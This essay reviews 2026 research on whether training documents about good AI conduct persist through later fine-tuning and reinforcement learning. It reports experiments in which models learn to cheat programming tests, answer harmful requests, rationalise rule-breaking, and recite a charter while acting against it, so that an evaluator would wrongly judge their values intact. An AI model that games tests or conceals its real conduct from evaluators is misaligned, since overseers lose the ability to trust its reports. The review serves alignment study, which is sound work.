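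A more direct attack removed the internal pattern that the models used to refuse requests. This made all of them vulnerable, but the models with early comments still did better on the dilemmas. Their values seem to have depended less on any one mechanism than their refusals did. Minder and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, so they don't know whether the advantage would remain after it.

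#### Why the studies disagree about timing

Tice and colleagues found much less benefit from introducing good examples early. After post-training, their models chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time if the examples had appeared throughout, and 15.2 per cent of the time if they had appeared only at the very end. When the models were tested before post-training, the late examples had the larger effect.

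The tests may explain part of the disagreement. The late documents in that study described situations like those in the questions, whereas the comments that Minder and colleagues inserted were about whatever each document discussed. Reading late in training could be enough to teach a model what to do in familiar kinds of situations, and early reading could matter more for unfamiliar ones.

But the stories about AIs reduced blackmail even though they came late in training and never mentioned it. The documents about the Model Spec also came late, and they affected conduct in a setting quite unlike the fine-tuning examples. Those studies used more capable models and long texts that explained the intended values, which may make up for a late start. Nobody has yet varied timing, length and model size in the same experiment. Minder and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that post-training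 cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining. Post-training made a large difference to Claude's conduct, though it may have done so by drawing on values Claude had already read about.

#### First and third person

In the smaller model, Minder and colleagues also tried comments in the third person, which barely improved how well the model followed the constitution. This suggests that a learner may need to encounter a value as its own, but the first-person comments also had the advantage of matching the fine-tuning answers, which were in the first person. The other three studies changed how models behaved using documents that mostly described an AI from outside. A first-person view therefore doesn't seem to be necessary, though it may help a model connect what it reads with the assistant.

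Early comments resemble a child's observation in that both start early and cover many subjects. A child hears what people think of cheating while she is still young, in connection with games, school, money and films. The comments also resemble her reactions to what she sees, such as deciding that her brother deserved his scolding. But a child forms those reactions herself, partly from how the people around her respond, and she sometimes disagrees with them. The model learned to predict reactions that somebody else had written, and all of them came from the same constitution.

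### What filtering shows about ordinary text

Two of the studies also removed some human-written text, which comes closer to showing what ordinary reading does. When Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, the misalignment rate fell from 45 to 31 per cent on the questions with matching documents and from 40 to 22 per cent on the others. So what people write about AI, including science fiction and warnings about its dangers, seems to affect how a small model predicts an AI will behave. But AI is a narrow subject, and the filter left in nearly everything people write about one another.

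Minder and colleagues ran a test that bears on Hinton's remark about serial killers' diaries. One of their comparison models was kept from learning from documents that the classifier had flagged as harmful. It did not improve on the dilemmas as the models trained with added comments did, and it put learning and creativity first, like the model trained on everything. Removing harmful text thus improved its values much less than adding good comments improved those of the other models.

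This is weak evidence against Hinton's advice, though, because the classifier was poor at finding harmful text. When another model re-examined 975 documents with the highest harm score, it rated fewer than 3 per cent as severe and 61 per cent as harmless. The harmless documents included source code, safety data sheets and records of who owns a web address. A parent probably wouldn't have worried about most of what the filter removed.

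Neither filter removed the scoldings, apologies and complaints about neighbours on which the argument from observation depends. Researchers could test the argument directly by choosing one minor norm, such as the rule against jumping a queue, and removing every passage in which someone objects to a breach of it. They could then check whether the model's answers still reflected the rule, and whether an assistant built from it would help a user jump a queue. This would take a lot of computing, since each training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on a powerful AI chip. The filter would also have to catch passages in which someone objects only by glaring.

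## Whether later training overrides what a model learned from documents

A developer that trains a model on documents about good conduct still has most of post-training to do. Tice and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of such documents lasted through the later training they tried, but none of that training rewarded the opposite conduct. A girl who has learned at home not to cheat will find it harder to stay honest if her friends at school admire her for cheating. Several studies from 2026 put language models in a similar position, and in some of them a very small amount of later training changed the models' behavior.

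### Charter or profit

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter that never mentions money. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has made fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the voyage needs. The voyage goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, and further rules settle ties. Another set described clerks who always hire the cheapest crew, because that leaves the most profit.

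The main experiment used GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy on 190 million tokens about the charter and another on the same number about profit, both mixed with ordinary text. They trained a control copy on ordinary text alone. After some general training in following instructions, each copy saw 8,192 sample assignments in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. The assistant in these examples named the crew without giving a reason, so they taught the task without showing whether the choice was based on the charter or on profit.

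On each test voyage, following the charter meant choosing a different crew from the most profitable one. The charter's crew cost on average about one and a half times as much as the cheapest. The table gives the percentage of voyages on which each copy chose the charter's crew, then the percentage on which it chose the cheapest. On the remaining voyages, the copy named another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

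| Documents | Ambiguous examples only | With 2% favouring profit | With 2% favouring the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Ordinary text only | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| About profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

When later training used only ambiguous examples, each copy acted on the motive described in its documents. This agrees with the cheese experiment by Li and colleagues, in which the documents a model was trained on earlier determined what it learned from examples that fit two explanations.

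The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with voyages where the two motives led to different choices and the assistant hired the cheapest crew. The copy trained on documents about the charter followed it only 13 per cent of the time, 8 percentage points more often than the control. Training on a billion tokens about the charter raised the figure only to 17 per cent.

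Contrary examples reversed the preference in both directions in two smaller models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, but not quite in GLM-4.5-Air. After those examples, the GLM-4.5-Air copy trained on documents about profit still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than it chose the charter's. Baines and colleagues nonetheless write that the preference reversed in either direction.

### How much evidence 164 examples contain

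The contrary evidence was stronger than the figure of 2 per cent makes it sound. The other 8,028 examples fitted both motives equally well, so all the evidence about motives in the fine-tuning favoured profit. Suppose a clerk who follows the charter breaks its rules to hire the cheapest crew 7 per cent of the time, and a clerk who seeks profit does so 92 per cent of the time, as the two copies did. The profit-seeker is then about 13 times as likely to produce each contrary example, so three of them multiply the odds in favour of profit by more than 2,000. An ideal reasoner would have switched to the profit explanation long before seeing all 164 contrary examples.

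So the result doesn't show that the model was unusually easy to change, but it should still worry developers who hope that documents will protect a model from faults in later training. A grader that checks only whether a task is finished will make mistakes only when finishing the task conflicts with behaving well, and those may be the only examples that distinguish a motive to finish tasks from a motive to behave well.

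In another version, 10 per cent of the examples favoured the charter, 10 per cent favoured profit and the rest fitted both. Most of the documents' effect disappeared here too, even though the evidence was balanced. A model that has learned to predict such examples should choose each crew about half the time when the motives conflict, whatever documents it was trained on earlier.

After ambiguous examples alone, the charter model followed the charter about as often when the researchers increased the sacrifice this required. After the 164 contrary examples, it followed the charter less and less as the sacrifice grew, so the charter would give people little protection in the cases where they most need it.

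### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Developers can't demonstrate good conduct in every situation, so they would like a model to apply rules it has only read about. To test whether a model would do so, Baines and colleagues used examples that always favoured the charter but depended on only five of its seven rules for choosing a crew. The other two rules, the limit of three runs a week and a preference for crews with more deferrals, appeared only in the documents.

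Models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, even without training on the charter documents. For the two rules that were not demonstrated, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model. Despite this gain, GLM-4.5-Air still chose wrongly about half the time, although its documents had covered both rules at length.

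About half of the charter documents worked through cases, naming crews and explaining which one the rules favoured. The rest described the rules and the clerks' attitude to them in general terms. When the researchers used only general descriptions for the two undemonstrated rules, the documents helped less with those rules. In another test, they removed the worked cases for every rule and trained the 12-billion-parameter model on the remaining descriptions, then on ambiguous examples. The usual documents had raised charter-following from 22 to 65 per cent, but the descriptions alone raised it only to 37 per cent.

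For profit, descriptions worked about as well as worked cases. The model chose the cheapest crew 79 per cent of the time after descriptions and 81 per cent after worked cases. But the control model already did so 69 per cent of the time, and "hire whoever costs least" is much simpler than seven rules applied in order. Answering in German is also a single simple habit, and the model did it as the assistant Pangolin after only reading that Pangolin does so. General descriptions may be enough for habits like these but not for rules that take practice to apply.

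The result was more discouraging for a second invented world, built around "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language with odd features such as a third truth value called Perhaps. The researchers wrote documents about it, then trained models on examples that used four of its new rules and left out four others. As this training went on, models of every size followed the four omitted rules less often. Practice on part of a set of rules may teach a learner that the rest don't matter. A child whose parents enforce only some household rules could easily come to the same conclusion.

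Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the charter documents. The researchers trained a different model, with 26 billion parameters, by rewarding correct assignments on voyages where both motives led to the same choice. When the model answered without reasoning first, the copy trained on the charter documents ended up only 8 per cent ahead of the control, and both usually chose profit. The rewards had not favoured profit, so perhaps comparing prices was the easier way to find rewarded answers.

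### Reciting the charter and hiring the cheapest crew

Baines and colleagues also tested two copies of GLM-4.5-Air that had been trained on documents about the charter. One had been trained only on ambiguous examples, and the other also on the 164 that favoured profit. The researchers gave both a multiple-choice quiz with 14 questions on each rule and asked how they would choose a crew. They also asked questions from outside the invented world, such as how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses, or whether to give an order to the supplier whose turn it is when another is cheaper.

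The two copies knew the charter about equally well, recited it about equally often, and said about equally often that they would follow a rule at the expense of profit. But the altered copy followed the charter on 13 per cent of the test voyages, compared with 90 per cent for the other copy. An evaluator who only talked to the altered copy would have concluded that its values were intact.

This resembles the gap between acquisition and performance in Bandura's film experiment, in which children who had not copied the man's attack could reproduce it when an adult offered them juice and stickers. But prompts that named the charter and told the 27-billion-parameter model to follow it did not significantly improve its behavior. The model followed the charter more often only when the prompt listed the rules.

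The causes also differ. The children had held back after seeing what happened to somebody else, without being trained to do anything different, whereas the altered model had been trained to hire the cheapest crew. The model is more like a child who learns a rule at home and then does the opposite at a summer job because the manager expects it.

Bandura also asked children to carry out the acts, whereas the model only had to answer questions about the charter. A model may be able to state rules without applying them reliably. The 26-billion-parameter model sometimes reasoned through the charter, quoting phrases it had read only in the documents, but then picked the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

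A closer parallel may be the children who called a successful aggressor wicked but still wanted to be like him. The likeness is limited, because such a child may feel torn or try to hide what she wants, and these results don't show that the model did either. The model could have learned from its documents how to answer questions about the charter, and from its examples how to fill in a ledger, without anything making the two agree.

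### Later training that doesn't contradict the documents

In the ship experiments, the later examples favored a change in the model's values. Most post-training covers other topics, such as mathematics or answering everyday requests, and might leave a model's values unchanged.

OpenAI tested this on models about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents by Tice and colleagues in which AIs behave well, trained another on 230,000 in which AIs behave badly, and skipped this stage for a third. It then gave all three supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

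On the multiple-choice questions that went with the documents, the three copies still ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. In conversation tests, the copy trained on good documents and the copy trained on bad ones mostly had similar results, and both did as well as the third copy or better. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the three copies didn't differ significantly on average. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did best.

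OpenAI says that the effects of the documents tend to disappear after reasoning training, and Baines and colleagues cite the work for this. But the differences on the matching questions remained, which suggests that the training didn't erase what the documents taught. The results fit better with a lesson that lasted but didn't extend far beyond the situations in the documents. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making the subject of good conduct more prominent to the model, which would explain why the behavior of the AIs in them mattered so little.

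In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, unrelated training did erode a value that a model had learned from documents. The documents, styled as reports from institutions, described projects that turned out better because they took animal welfare into account, but never told the reader to care about animals. After training on about 3,000 of them, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 77 per cent on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40 per cent after training on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison favoured the documents, which contained 5.12 million tokens on the subject, compared with about 190,000 in the answers.

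According to the paper's abstract, this advantage was gone after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of ordinary, unrelated instructions. The paper's list of contributions nevertheless says that the increase in compassion survives conventional fine-tuning. Both could be true if the effect survives fine-tuning on fewer examples, but it is safer to rely on the abstract. The loss looks more like forgetting than reasoning, since nothing in the instructions counted against compassion or gave an ideal reasoner any reason to change its mind.

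The test had only 26 questions, and the researchers used far less text in both stages of training than a company would. They suggest that developers may need to take deliberate steps to preserve values a model learned from documents.

### Rewarding what the documents forbid

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, made the later training as hostile as they could. They started by teaching the openly available model gpt-oss-20b a constitution of five rules, including to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. They used synthetic documents, sample answers and reinforcement learning in which another model judged how well each answer followed the rules. They call the result a character-trained model.

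They then used reinforcement learning to reward breaking a rule. In one version, they rewarded the model for answering harmful requests worded as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8 per cent to 82 per cent in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60 per cent by then, and had roughly caught up by 120 steps.

Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on some of the other requests slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65 per cent. Oddly, a model whose constitution left out the rule against harm took about as long to change as the others, so the delay can't have come from that rule in particular.

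In the other version, the models worked on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating the tests. Character-trained models learned to cheat here too, but they still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on short written tasks unlike the programming ones. Their rate of lying hardly rose after the training on harmful requests. So the rewards overrode the constitution mainly on the kinds of tasks that were rewarded, and part of the constitution's effect remained on other tasks.

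The models that knew the constitution also made more excuses. They reasoned that their rules didn't cover the request before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, for example because a homemade knife is "just a small weapon". The original model did so before only 34 per cent of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. In this case, what the models had learned about the norm changed their explanations more than their conduct. Similarly, a child who takes something despite knowing that stealing is wrong has more need to claim they were borrowing it than a child who never learned the rule.

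Explaining the rules made little difference. This seems to conflict with the finding by Li and colleagues that models reinterpret their rules less often when they have read the reasons behind them. But Khursheed and colleagues gave a substantive reason in only one constitution, where they derived all the other rules from American interests. The model was to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on trust, which is a weak reason not to help somebody make a weapon. The experiment doesn't show that a better reason would fail, although the rewards might well have overcome a better reason too.

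### Drift back towards pretraining

Other evidence suggests that what models learn early is hard to undo. Tice and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ji and colleagues, which found that language models resist further training and return to tendencies from pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports that the same work found that more fine-tuning quickly erases what earlier fine-tuning taught, while behaviour from pretraining lasts much better.

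This conflicts with the ship experiments only if documents about a charter count as pretraining. They have the same form as pretraining documents, but the model is trained on them late and in small quantities. The 190 million tokens about the charter are less than 0.05% of the 500 billion that Tice and colleagues used to pretrain a much smaller model. If models drift back towards what they learned first and most, they should drift away from late documents as well as from late fine-tuning.

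The figures for ships give this some support. Without any special documents, GLM-4.5-Air chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's, so the 164 profit examples pushed the charter model towards a preference that GLM-4.5-Air already had. The copy trained on documents about profit changed less when it was given contrary examples. In the smaller models, though, a few contrary examples reversed both preferences, so an existing preference for profit can't be the main explanation.

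Whether the effect of the documents lasts also depends on whether "lasting" refers to knowledge or behaviour. The altered clerk still knew the charter but no longer habitually acted on it. If fine-tuning mostly changes which familiar behaviour a model uses by default, a small amount can switch the default and another small amount can switch it back. One could test this by giving the altered clerk a few examples that favour the charter. A model that has read about the charter should return to its rules after fewer examples than a model that has not.

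When later training agrees with the documents, the model benefits from both. Anthropic's post on the Model Spec experiments reports that models first trained on 41 million tokens about the spec behaved better than models trained only on fine-tuning examples, at every amount reported from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Together with the ship experiments, this suggests that documents help most when later examples support them or leave the matter open, and help little when the examples contradict them.

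### A formal account of order

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how long good conduct lasts in an environment that stops rewarding it. In the model, an agent repeatedly has to choose between completing a task and following a rule. For example, when someone asks an assistant for a document it should not share, the assistant can complete the task by sending the document or follow the rule by withholding it.

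The agent counts how often its surroundings have rewarded each choice and completes the task with probability

f = (α + t) / (α + β + t + c)

Here t is the number of times the task was the rewarded choice, c is the number of times the rule was, and α and β represent the agent's leanings before experience. The agent updates t and c whichever choice it made. In that respect it resembles a child who learns from seeing what happens to other people.

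Let α and β both be 1. After 100 occasions on which people rewarded withholding the document, the agent sends it with probability 1/102 (about 1 per cent). Developers then move the agent to a sandbox, a test environment in which a program rewards only finished tasks. After 20 occasions there, the probability rises to 21/122 (about 17 per cent), and after 100 it reaches one half. The agent's resistance to a complete reversal therefore grows in proportion to its earlier experience.

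Protection against a first violation grows much more slowly. If an evaluator checks one decision on each occasion, a violation in the sandbox becomes more likely than not after about √(2c log 2) occasions, where c is the number of good experiences and log is the natural logarithm. That is about 12 occasions after 100 good experiences and only 37 after 1,000. An agent with a long upbringing can therefore behave well overall and still commit an early violation.

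The order of this learner's experiences doesn't affect where it ends up, because only the totals count. Twenty occasions in the sandbox followed by 100 among people also give 21/122. Order does matter for a learner that forgets, such as the one Brennan and colleagues describe, which moves a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever was rewarded most recently. If the fraction is a tenth, this learner sends the document 88 per cent of the time after 100 occasions among people followed by 20 in the sandbox, and almost never after the same occasions in the opposite order. Seven occasions in the sandbox are enough to raise the rate above one half, however long it had spent among people beforehand.

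The researchers ran their experiments on small neural networks in an artificial environment with 144 situations. The networks encountered each situation about 139 times while simulated people supplied the rewards, and then entered a sandbox. A network that learned to predict which choice would be rewarded, and kept training on its whole history, broke the rules 12 per cent of the time after about 21 sandbox encounters with each situation. The same kind of network trained only on its newest experience broke them more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four such encounters.

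Developers can repeat earlier training during later training, as Minder and colleagues did by mixing earlier safety examples into their chemistry training. This is less reliable when the later training rewards bad conduct. Khursheed and colleagues continued to reward their models for following the constitution, but this only slowed the models and didn't reduce cheating at all.

Children get something like this practice without anyone arranging it. A girl whose friends reward her for cheating still goes home every evening to a family that disapproves of it, so she keeps having the kind of experience she learned from earlier. A language model usually finishes training on documents before its training with rewards begins.

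The ship clerk model behaved more like the forgetful learner than the one that keeps counts, because 164 later examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. But the theory keeps a separate count for each situation, and reading about clerks may not qualify as experience of being one. The mathematics does not determine how much a description should add to the counts.

Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment, not yet run, on an openly available language model. They would train it on human judgements and then in a sandbox, and also in the reverse order, varying the length of each stage and whether the model keeps practising on its earlier training. They would then measure how soon it breaks a rule and how much human feedback it takes to undo what it learned in the sandbox. The good influence in this design comes from people's judgements of which action is right, so testing the effect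 of documents would require another group of models that only read about those judgements before entering the sandbox.
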